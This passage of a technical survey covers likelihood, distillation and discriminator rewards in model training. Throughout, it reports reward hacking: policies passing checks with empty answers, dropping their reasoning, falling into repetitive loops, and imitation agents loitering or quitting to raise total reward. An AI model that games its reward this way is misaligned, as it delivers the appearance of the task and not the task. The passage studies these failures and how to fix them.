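| Reward | Constraint score (0–100) | Quality (1–10) | Average log-likelihood | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
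| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Without the lower bound, the policy went back to terse, improbable responses like those of the policy trained on checks alone. Without the upper bound, responses grew longer and quality fell, but far less than under the direct bonus. A bonus that stays the same above $\ell_0$ does not reward further increases in likelihood, so much of the benefit seems to come from replacing a rising bonus with a flat one.

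CALIF trades some constraint satisfaction for quality. Across the same five configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the average constraint score was 34.64 with CALIF and 44.93 with the checks alone. Average quality was 4.59 with CALIF, slightly above its level before training, and 2.96 without it. Part of the ten-point gap in constraint scores comes from useless responses that pass the checks. For example, when asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, the policy trained on the checks alone replied "config", which passes. On prompts where the response failed the checks before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points with the checks alone and 0.28 with CALIF.

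A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty's weight on the 1.7-billion-parameter model until quality was back at 3.98, but the constraint score had risen only from 22.22 to 23.00. CALIF reached 28.78 at about the same quality. The penalty discourages every departure from the starting model, including those needed to satisfy a constraint, while the band lets the policy change as long as its responses remain about as likely as before.

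The method needs no extra model. The builder generates two responses per prompt in advance, and during training the frozen model makes at most one additional pass over each response. Using a judge model's scores as the reward instead generally led to higher ratings for quality. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 5.43 when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 5.23 when trained with CALIF. That comparison favours training with the judge, because the reward and the final evaluation used the same judging instructions. On three other benchmarks, which grade responses against written criteria, CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checks alone did so in 14.

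CALIF still relies on a single average per response, so a policy could in principle keep that average inside the band by mixing improbable nonsense with predictable filler. The trained model's share of unique two-token sequences was 0.698, close to the starting model's 0.713, so it had not gone back to loops. The method also depends on the starting model answering the plain request well, because both bounds come from its responses.

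### Rewarding reasoning by the probability of a known answer

Another family of rewards uses likelihood in a safer place. The policy writes some reasoning, the training program puts the correct answer after it, and the reward is the probability that the policy gives to that answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. With question $x$, reasoning $z$ and known answer $a^*$, the reward is

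$$r(z) = \pi(a^* \mid x, z).$$

VeriFree rewards reasoning by the probability that the policy then assigns to the reference answer. If only one string counts as correct, this is the policy's chance of answering correctly after that reasoning, so the expected reward is the same as if a program checked a sampled answer. The estimate is less noisy because it does not depend on which answer the policy samples. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 33.3% to 46.9% with VeriFree and to 47.0% with a trained verifier model.

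The policy does not write the text being scored, so it cannot earn a high reward with an empty or repetitive answer. The choice between summing and averaging log-probabilities is also nearly harmless. The known answer to a given question has a fixed length, so averaging only changes how much weight each question gets, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues note. Under GRPO even that change cancels, because dividing every reward in a group by the same number does not affect the normalised values.

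The policy controls the reasoning, and any reasoning that makes the known answer more probable earns reward, even if it is unsound. *NOVER* (2025) trained models on tasks from general reasoning to story writing, with a reward based on the perplexity of the known answer. It reports two kinds of failure in a simplified version of the method. In some runs the reasoning grew into overlong, garbled text that broke the required format. In others it shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the question's academic discipline.

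*NOVER* attributes both failures to a mismatch between the policy and the model that computed the perplexity, which did not keep up as the policy changed. The formula may also have contributed to the overlong reasoning. It divides the logarithm of the perplexity by $1+\log n$, where $n$ is the number of reasoning tokens, so longer reasoning gets a lower, and therefore better, score even when the answer is no more probable. If the answer's average log-probability is −1, the score is 1.35 with ten tokens of reasoning and 1.13 with a thousand. Updating the scoring model every 100 steps fixed most of the problem. The full method also withholds reward from outputs in the wrong format and adds a reward for reasoning that is both shorter and better than that of competing outputs. With these changes, training remained stable for more than 200,000 steps.

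Long answers create a different problem because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one unexpected word can shrink it enormously. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the example of three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05, which might reflect only a choice between synonyms, multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. They therefore reward the average token probability. When they switched to a likelihood reward in an ablation, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

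Averaging has its own weakness. In a 50-token answer, a single token may contain the conclusion, and getting it completely wrong lowers the average by at most 0.02. Most of the other tokens are easy to predict given the correct answer up to that point. Yu and colleagues reduce the credit for these easy tokens by subtracting the score that the answer gets with no reasoning, and they set any negative result to zero. Without this step, the TheoremQA score fell by 2.7 points. They also checked for a length bias and found an average correlation of only −0.06 between reward and response length. However, they measured this on responses from an existing model, so it is weak evidence about what a policy would find under long optimisation.

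Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. On mathematics problems with short answers, all of them worked about as well as checking the answer. On proofs and open-ended replies, the models learned almost nothing from plain probability. A 100-token answer with an average log-probability of −1.3 per token has a probability below $10^{-56}$, so every piece of reasoning earns practically zero. Log-probability gave a usable signal, but the models stopped reasoning. On proofs, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9. Across both models and both kinds of long answer, the final length was between 5 and 17 tokens, including formatting. Average probability had the same effect.

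Even with shortened reasoning, the trained models predicted the answers as well as models fine-tuned on the same answers without reasoning. But the reward was meant to teach useful reasoning, and the policy raised its score by removing it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a likely trigger in the starting models, which tended to give the correct answer a lower log-probability when their reasoning was longer. Strengthening the KL penalty or penalizing short reasoning kept the reasoning long but made the results worse. The researchers point to earlier work that trained about ten times longer and eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers, so the collapse may be partly due to limited training compute. *GeneralThinker* (2026) still uses the summed log-probability of the known answer, as a finer-grained signal than marking an answer right or wrong.

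These rewards may also train a model to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reasoning arrives at 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. Some earlier log-probability methods train the model to write "6" after that reasoning as strongly as after sound reasoning. VeriFree weights this part of the update by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which is low after bad reasoning. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that this difference helps explain why VeriFree did better than the earlier methods.

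When a policy can pass the answer along directly, a high answer probability may mean that it has done so. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains one model to rewrite questions so that a second model can solve them. The rewriter could succeed by including the answer in the question, so the training penalizes rewrites that make the correct answer much more predictable to a judge model.

### A likelihood bonus in human ratings

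A developer may be rewarding likelihood without knowing it. Many reward models learn from people's ratings of responses, and Zhang and colleagues argue that people rate ordinary text more highly because it is ordinary. They call this typicality bias and base their argument on psychological findings that people tend to like what is familiar and trust what is easy to read. A reward model that learned these ratings perfectly would also learn the bias, and a policy trained with it would sharpen its distribution as if it were given an explicit bonus for likelihood.

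To estimate the bias, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then measured each response's log-likelihood per token under two large base models, which are trained only to predict text, and fitted a model in which helpfulness depends on this log-likelihood with weight $\alpha$. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Under the usual model of pairwise preferences, these weights imply that when two responses differ by one nat per token, raters prefer the more likely one about 64% to 66% of the time.

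The estimate is good evidence that likelihood and approval are correlated, but weaker evidence that people reward typicality for its own sake. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, completeness and relevance. If the better-written response is also the more predictable one, some of the measured effect is a preference for good writing.

The size of the effect on a trained policy is also uncertain, because the estimate of 0.57 uses log-likelihood per token, while the sharpening formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response. With a KL weight of 0.04, putting 0.57 straight into the formula raises the starting model's probabilities to a power of about 15. Converting the units first gives a power of 1.07 for 200-token responses, which is like lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.93. With a KL weight of 0.001, the converted power is 3.9. Typicality bias could therefore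 have a minor or major influence, depending largely on the KL weight.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which changes the prompt and leaves the policy as it is. A user who asks for one joke about coffee gets the joke the model is most likely to tell. If the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the most likely reply is a list, and a typical list contains different jokes. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in this way, the probabilities it gave were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives separate evidence of a gap between what models can describe and what they produce. It asked models to choose evenly among options, one choice per call, and more than 94% of calls returned the same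 option.

In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request, measured by the distance between embeddings. Human raters also saw more variety. On a scale from 1 to 4, their diversity scores rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes, from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems and from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories. Asking for a plain list of jokes, without probabilities, already scored 2.93, so the probabilities added little for jokes. They did account for most of the improvement on poems and stories. The basic version of the method also lowered writing quality somewhat, though less for larger models.

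*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling had no general advantage over asking for all the answers. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o gave 92.8% of the correct answers within 100 responses when asked for all of them, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For Llama 8B the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Verbalized Sampling is an easy way for a user to get more variety from a finished model, but training on a biased reward still narrows the policy.

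### Other explanations of bland output

Zhang and colleagues' own experiments suggest that ratings are only part of the cause. They measured the diversity of poems at successive training stages of Tülu 3, an open model family. The base model scored 45.4%. The score for a direct request was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse responses. About 70% of the loss occurred before preference training, so a bias in preference ratings cannot have caused that part. Some of it may come from learning to follow instructions at all.

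*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss of diversity in Olmo 3, an open model family with a released checkpoint from every training stage. It compares two versions that went through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in the same order but with different data. The "Think" version, fine-tuned on reasoning written by only two teacher models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity in fine-tuning and 4% in preference training. The "Instruct" version, which learned from a wider range of sources, lost 38% in fine-tuning and 23% in preference training. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity on average.

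On this evidence, the breadth of the examples matters at least as much as the ratings. The comparison is imperfect because the developers started the Instruct version from the fine-tuned Think model, so its 38% is the loss of variety that remained after the broader data had restored some of it.

The narrowing was easy to miss in the wording. On story prompts, the Think model's vocabulary became more varied, but its stories became more alike in meaning, and the average distance between their embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A count of unique phrases, like the one that exposed the loops in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, would have suggested an improvement. A judge model also preferred the new stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but it compared stories one pair at a time, so it could not penalise a model for repeating much the same story.

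Another explanation is the training objective, since maximising expected reward favours collapse whatever the raters prefer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, so that common outcomes receive less and the policy produces each outcome in proportion to its reward. This explanation is compatible with typicality bias, because a biased reward determines which outputs score highest and the objective then concentrates the policy on them.

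*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared the similarity among model outputs with the similarity among the data they were meant to match, and found that some models were more varied than the data, not too uniform. Adding variety to those models' outputs would make them resemble the data less.

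## Rewarding agreement with a teacher model's token probabilities

On-policy distillation trains the policy, called the student, to match the token probabilities of a stronger model, the teacher, on text the student has written. This adds the entropy term that a plain likelihood reward lacks. A builder who cannot see the teacher's probabilities can use a discriminator instead. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of the Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 families of language models all use on-policy distillation.

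### A reward for each token

In the recipe from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, the student writes a response and the teacher reads it in a single pass, without writing anything. If $h_t$ is the prompt and all the text before token $y_t$, that token earns

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid h_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. A token with probability 0.6 under the teacher and 0.3 under the student earns 0.69, and training makes it more probable. If the two probabilities are swapped, the token earns −0.69 and becomes less probable.

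At each prefix, the average reward over the student's possible next tokens is the negative reverse KL divergence between student and teacher. The student therefore maximises it by matching the teacher's whole distribution rather than only its most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means the student's behaviour is probable under the teacher.

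This argument has two weaknesses. First, a small student may be unable to match the teacher, and the outcome then depends on which of the policies it can learn scores best. Second, the teacher's probabilities are conditional on the preceding text, which the student wrote, so the teacher may have to score continuations of text that it would almost never have produced itself.

### Why repetition scores well

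A phrase becomes more probable each time it repeats, so a teacher may continue a loop that it would never have started. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) tested this by cutting off student responses 200 tokens after they began to repeat and having the teacher, Qwen3-8B, continue them. The teacher continued the repetition in 93% of cases.

Suppose a student starts a loop with a token that has probability 0.1 under the student and 0.0001 under the teacher. That token gets a reward of −6.9. The next 2,000 tokens repeat a phrase that both models predict almost perfectly, so each gets about zero. A real attempt at the problem might take 300 tokens and average −0.3 per token, for a total of −90. The loop scores better whether the builder sums or averages the rewards. Matching the teacher on ordinary text would score even better, but a weak student can't do that.

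Averaging also lets a student dilute penalties with filler, as *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes. In the example, the −6.9 becomes an average of −0.003. The paper also reports an opposite exploit, in which a student earned a high reward by settling on extremely short, safe responses.

### Ranking responses by the teacher's reward

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, looked for this bias in the student's responses before training. They sampled responses to competition mathematics problems, ranked them by average teacher reward, divided them into ten equal groups and compared the groups' correctness, length and repetition. They did this for two pairs of models. In the first, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which other researchers had made by further training the student's starting model with reinforcement learning. In the second,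 Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

With the JustRL teacher, responses with higher rewards were more often correct and tended to be shorter, and none of the responses was severely repetitive. With the Qwen3-4B teacher, even the highest-reward responses were almost never correct, and length and repetition rose with the reward. One response in the top tenth by reward, to a problem about a walk to a coffee shop, was a few stray characters followed by "T 10" repeated more than 2,000 times. Larger Qwen3 teachers, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, gave a similar pattern.

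Training then amplified whatever the teacher's reward favoured:

| Model | Correct (%) | Average length (thousands of tokens) | Cut off at length limit (%) | Severely repetitive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL teacher | 39.3 | 9.30 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| Its student before training | 20.9 | 11.19 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Its student after training | 37.1 | 9.72 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6 | 3.09 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
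| Its student before training | 0.2 | 1.18 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Its student after training | 5.4 | 8.16 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

The loss settled smoothly in both runs, so the collapse was not visible in the training curves. It could not be seen in the teacher's own writing either, since Qwen3-4B almost never produces such text. Cui and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points, so the label would be doubtful if accuracy were the only goal. But developers also want responses that finish, and removing the overlong ones from training raised accuracy further.

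They did this by masking responses that reached the length limit, so that those responses no longer contributed to the update. Average accuracy over four sets of competition problems rose from 10.16% to 13.24%, although only about a tenth of the responses still counted. With the 8- and 30-billion-parameter teachers, the gains were 0.51 and 2.58 points. But this mask can miss loops. Another response in the top tenth repeated a line of nonsense more than 2,000 times and then stopped before the limit.

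The other remedy was a warm-up, which replaced the base model with a version that had already been supervised fine-tuned. This student rarely wrote loops, so the reward had few to amplify. It never collapsed, and it reached 16.38%. It also started out more accurate, so some of its lead over the masked run is probably unrelated to loops.

### Other causes of growing length

Responses can also grow longer when the student and teacher use different end-of-text tokens, as a base model and a chat model may. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) shows how distillation can amplify this difference until the student rarely ends its responses. The student is following the reward here too, but the cause is a formatting mismatch that a builder can fix directly.

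*How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) notes in its review of this work that fixing the end-token mismatch does not remove all the growth in response length. The mismatch may have contributed to the collapse that Cui and colleagues studied, since their student was a base model and its teacher was not. A response that reaches the length limit never produces an end token, so it avoids any penalty for using the wrong one.

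Penalizing KL divergence from the starting student helps in some settings. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) combined this penalty with training on a mixture of the student's responses and reference solutions. This prevented the collapse into truncated responses and improved mathematics performance by an average of 7.2%. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports that a larger student's responses grew longer and more repetitive even as its task scores improved modestly. Masking special tokens reduced the growth in length, and a KL penalty nearly eliminated truncation. The strength of the penalty presumably matters, because Cui and colleagues' run collapsed despite a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001.

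*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that the student's responses grew longer than the teacher's during training and contained more words such as "wait" and "actually". Builders can also keep loops that the student develops later out of the training data by sampling responses only once, from the initial student, and having the teacher score those. But the student then gets no feedback on the text it currently writes.

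### A loss that fell while repetition rose

The reward above uses only the token that the student happened to write, which makes it noisy. Many builders instead compare the two models' probabilities for a shortlist of tokens at each position. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried both versions on agents that fix bugs in software repositories, with GLM-5.2 as the teacher and the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air as the student. With the single-token reward, the share of issues the student resolved in a multilingual benchmark rose from 41.6% to 45.0%, and the student showed no repetition during training. With the shortlist, the loss fell overall while repetition rose sharply, and the run collapsed.

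Their explanation lies in the formula. Let $p$ and $q$ be the student's and teacher's probabilities, let $K$ be the student's most probable tokens, and let $Z$ be the student's total probability on them. The loss at one position is

$$\ell = \sum_{v \in K} \frac{p(v)}{Z}\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

and the program treats $Z$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. The gradient then has two parts:

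$$\nabla \ell = \sum_{v \in K} \frac{p(v)}{Z}\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\,\nabla \log p(v) + \nabla \log Z.$$

Only the sum depends on the teacher. If the shortlist were the entire vocabulary, $Z$ would always be 1 and the last term would vanish. With a shorter list, reducing the loss also reduces $Z$, which moves probability to tokens the teacher has not scored. This pressure remains even when the student agrees with the teacher on every token in the shortlist.

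If this explanation is right, the collapse was reward hacking of the builder's approximation, not the result of a flaw in the teacher's probabilities. He and colleagues present this as a potential mechanism and did not test it by removing the extra term. The same loss improved a smaller Qwen student on all three benchmarks. They suggest that GLM-4.5-Air was more vulnerable because it more often produced tokens to which its teacher gave very low probability. A separate experiment in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the mechanism. It used shortlists that combined both models' top tokens, and training diverged unless the probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1.

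### Supervision that weakens along the student's text

Liu and colleagues mainly studied a different problem: the teacher's scores become less informative as the student's text gets longer. A 1.5-billion-parameter student began solutions to mathematics problems, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher continued them after prefixes of different lengths. As the prefixes got longer, the teacher reached the right answer less often and gave a lower probability to its top choice of next token. That probability stayed much higher when the teacher had generated the prefix itself.

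When the teacher spreads its probability widely, $\log \pi_T$ is similar for many tokens, so the reward depends mostly on $-\log \pi_S$. Liu and colleagues argue that this remaining term reinforces the student's existing tendencies. But $-\log \pi_S$ is largest for tokens to which the student assigns low probability, so rewarding it should instead make the student more random. In either case, the teacher no longer corrects mistakes. In their experiments, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 42.9% when they limited training responses to 3,000 tokens, 45.8% at 9,000 and 43.3% at 39,000.

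This is a weak signal and involves no exploitation, but Liu and colleagues' remedy did lead to exploitation. They added a reward for choosing tokens that leave the teacher more confident about the next token than the student's other likely choices would. With a limit of 39,000 tokens, this raised accuracy on the 2026 AIME from 30.0% to 34.9%, but with a limit of 3,000 it lowered accuracy. When they multiplied the weight on this reward by ten, accuracy on the 2024 problems fell from 46.7% to 37.1%, below the result of ordinary distillation. The student had learned to write repetitive sequences, which make the teacher confident whether or not they help to solve the problem.

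### A better teacher that lowers the true reward

Even if the teacher's probabilities are exact and the student can match them, an update towards the teacher can make the student worse. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove this with three possible outputs:

| Output | True reward | Student | Teacher | Log-ratio | Change in student's probability |
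|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.79 | +0.013 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −2.20 | −0.064 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.26 | +0.052 |

The teacher has a higher expected true reward (0.325) than the student (0.275). The distillation reward is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_T/\pi_S)$, which averages −0.77 over the student's outputs. An idealised update (a natural-gradient step) changes each output's probability by the product of the step size, the output's current probability, and its log-ratio minus that average. The last column shows these changes for a step size of 0.1.

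The student writes mediocre outputs far more often than the teacher, so the update makes them much less likely. The bad output gains most of the probability they lose, because the student already writes it half the time and its log-ratio is above average. The excellent output has the highest log-ratio but gains little, because the student gives it a probability of only 0.05. Expected true reward drops from 0.275 to 0.256, even though the student is now closer to the teacher.

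The drop in true reward is temporary in this example. With very small steps, the student's distribution follows a weighted geometric mean of its starting distribution and the teacher's, with the teacher's weight growing from 0 to 1. True reward falls to about 0.23, returns to its starting value when the teacher's weight is about 0.8, and ends at 0.325. If training stopped before true reward recovered, the distillation objective would have improved while the results got worse, which fits the definition of reward hacking. The path that training takes causes the drop, since the optimum has a higher true reward than the starting point.

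Agrawal and colleagues propose minimising the forward cross-entropy instead, which weights each output by the teacher's probability. With this objective, their idealised update moves the student's probabilities in a straight line towards the teacher's. The same step of 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.075, 0.41 and 0.515, and true reward rises to 0.28. The bad output still becomes more common, because the teacher produces it more often than the student does, but the excellent output gains enough probability to compensate.

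They tested the idea on self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as an error message or a correct solution. After five hours of training on science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 76.1% with their method and 73.0% with a reverse-KL method. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL's direction, because their method also scores each token on later disagreement with the teacher. The usual reward leaves out later disagreement, and they prove in a two-step example that this can leave a student permanently worse off. But Thinking Machines Lab found no practical benefit from counting later tokens. Counting them might even do harm in the loop example, since the student and teacher hardly disagree once the loop has begun.

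### When training stalls and when it works

On-policy distillation sometimes fails simply because optimisation stalls and the reward stops improving. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained students for 200 updates with seven different teachers. With the two teachers that were copies of the student trained further with reinforcement learning, the loss fell by an average of 96.2%. With the five larger teachers, it fell by only 25.1% and then stayed high. On programming tasks, a 4-billion-parameter student gained 7.7 points from its further-trained copy and 0.75 from a 14-billion-parameter teacher, and it showed no sign of exploiting either teacher.

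Zhao and colleagues found that a measure of the gradient's strength dropped about tenfold while most of the loss remained, but they could not establish why. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's responses first did not help in the two settings where they tried it, although the same kind of warm-up prevented the collapse in Cui and colleagues' experiment. Builders therefore have good reason to identify which failure they have before choosing a remedy. The reward is at fault if the loss falls while responses get worse, whereas a loss that stays high means the student is not learning from the reward.

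Noise can also hinder training. In a toy experiment by Jin and colleagues, a student learned from a fixed teacher distribution over 80 options. The student's top choice changed about 7 times during training when the teacher strongly favoured a few options, and 84 times when the teacher was uncertain. They propose adding a forward-KL term wherever the teacher's entropy is high. For a 4-billion-parameter student, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 5.05 points. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also traces instability to the single-token reward, as well as to unreliable teacher guidance on the student's prefixes and mismatched tokens. Its revised objective performed 19.8% better than the standard version.

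Under good conditions, the method takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen team in which an 8-billion-parameter model scored 74.4% on the 2024 AIME after 1,800 GPU-hours of distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. In Thinking Machines' own replication, a student that had already been through extensive fine-tuning improved from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success: the student and teacher should have compatible ways of reasoning, and the teacher should have abilities that the student's training has not already covered. A teacher that is a further-trained copy of the student is likely to meet both.

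Even then, distillation may mostly make existing abilities more reliable. Cui and colleagues found that their successful JustRL run raised the success rate on 90.6% of the problems the initial student could already solve. They also drew up to 1,024 responses per problem from the initial student, checked doubtful solutions by hand, and found no problem that only the trained student had solved.

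## Setting up a discriminator reward

A builder who has only demonstrations, such as recordings of a person steering a robot arm, can train a discriminator on them. The standard method comes from research on control, where a policy acts over many steps. At each step, the policy receives a state, such as the positions and speeds of the arm's joints, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state. An episode is one run, from the starting state until the task ends or time runs out.

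A discriminator usually gives a story a single score, but in control tasks it scores every step, and the policy maximises the total over the episode. That total depends on the number of steps as well as on how human each step looks, so a policy can raise its reward by changing the episode's length.

### The training loop

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the loop that most later work follows. The method, GAIL for short, has six steps:

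1. Collect demonstrations and store them as pairs, each made up of a state and the action the demonstrator took in it.
2. Let the current policy act for several episodes, and store its pairs too.
3. Update the discriminator so that its output $D(s,a)$, the estimated probability that a pair came from the demonstrations, rises on the demonstrated pairs and falls on the policy's.
4. Give each of the policy's steps the reward $-\log(1-D)$.
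5. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, so that actions become more probable when high rewards follow them.
6. Return to step 2 with the new policy and the new discriminator.

Ho and Ermon's formulas use $D$ for the probability that a pair came from the policy, while most later papers use it for the probability that the pair came from the demonstrations. Mixing the two conventions trains the policy to be as unlike the demonstrations as possible.

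In step 5, Ho and Ermon limit how far the policy can move in one update, measured by KL divergence from the previous policy. This keeps noisy gradients from changing the policy too much at once. Unlike the KL penalty used with language models, the limit doesn't tie the policy to its starting point, so the policy can move any distance over many updates.

With an optimal discriminator, the loop reduces the difference between how often the policy and the demonstrator visit each state–action pair. Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning, which is supervised fine-tuning applied to control, on nine simulated tasks. On the hardest, a running humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance, while GAIL matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that GAIL can learn from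 as few as 200 demonstrated steps, but that the policy may need 25 million steps of its own practice.

### Keeping a reward after training

A finished GAIL discriminator gives 0.5 to everything, but Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that a builder could reuse. Their method, AIRL, gives the discriminator a fixed structure:

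$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The program fills in $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the current policy gives to the action, and only $f$ is learned. The policy's reward is then

$$\log D - \log(1-D) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

which is a learned reward plus an entropy term. When the policy matches the demonstrator, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere but $f$ still equals the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions.

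The learned $f$ may describe the demonstrator's route and contain little information about the goal. Many different rewards produce the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward that depends only on the state and a second term that captures the credit for progress towards good states. They tested the result in a maze after moving the wall to block the demonstrated path. Only the policies trained on the state-only reward reached the goal consistently. They also disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy retrained on the learned reward scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for a GAIL policy transferred unchanged and 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward.

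On tasks that did not change, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well. Later work often keeps AIRL's reward formula but drops its special discriminator. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare such design choices. They found that filling in the policy's probability in the discriminator, as AIRL does, hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with an algorithm that learns from stored experience.

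### Turning a probability into a reward

The three common reward formulas are $-\log(1-D)$, $\log D$, and the log-ratio $\log D - \log(1-D)$. All three rise with $D$, so they rank single steps identically. But they differ in sign, which determines whether an extra step adds to the total reward or subtracts from it.

Suppose a policy can finish a task in 10 steps that look exactly like the demonstrator's ($D = 0.5$). It can also loiter for 100 steps that look rather unlike them ($D = 0.2$), or end the episode after a single bad step ($D = 0.1$), for example by falling over. Without discounting, the totals are:

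| Formula | Sign | Finish | Loiter | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | Always positive | 6.9 | 22.3 | 0.1 |
| $\log D$ | Always negative | −6.9 | −160.9 | −2.3 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | Either | 0 | −138.6 | −2.2 |

The positive formula favours loitering and the negative one favours quitting, even though the discriminator correctly gives the highest score to the steps that finish the task. In both cases, the unwanted behaviour maximises the total reward.

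Kostrikov and colleagues show this with a task that has three states: a start, a midpoint and a goal. The demonstrator goes from the start to the midpoint to the goal. The policy goes to the midpoint, back to the start, to the midpoint again and then to the goal. The step from start to midpoint makes up half of the steps in both cases, so an optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 for it and the positive formula gives a reward of 0.69. The final step makes up half of the demonstrator's steps and a quarter of the policy's, so the discriminator outputs two thirds and the reward is 1.10. The step back to the start never occurs in the demonstrations, so its reward is zero. The total reward is therefore 1.79 for the direct route and 2.48 for the detour.

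Updating the discriminator does not remove the incentive to loop. The step from start to midpoint makes up half of all steps the policy takes, however often it loops, so each extra loop adds another 0.69 of reward.

Discounting, which shrinks a reward by a constant factor for each step of delay, rarely helps either. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) describes an idealised case in which an agent earns more by looping than by finishing whenever the factor is above 0.618, and builders usually set it to about 0.99.

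The log-ratio gives the right order in the table only because the policy can already finish in steps that look like the demonstrator's. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell the policy's steps from the demonstrator's. If a genuine ten-step attempt has $D = 0.2$ throughout, its total reward is −13.9, while quitting after one step gives −2.2. Kostrikov and colleagues report that policies trained with this formula commonly learned to end episodes early for this reason.

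The bias can also make a reward look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop without falling, using an untrained discriminator that gave 0.5 to every step. The positive formula then gives a reward of 0.69 for each step the robot stays up. The robot reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and outperformed behavioural cloning, although its reward contained no information from the demonstrations. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the policy has learned to imitate.

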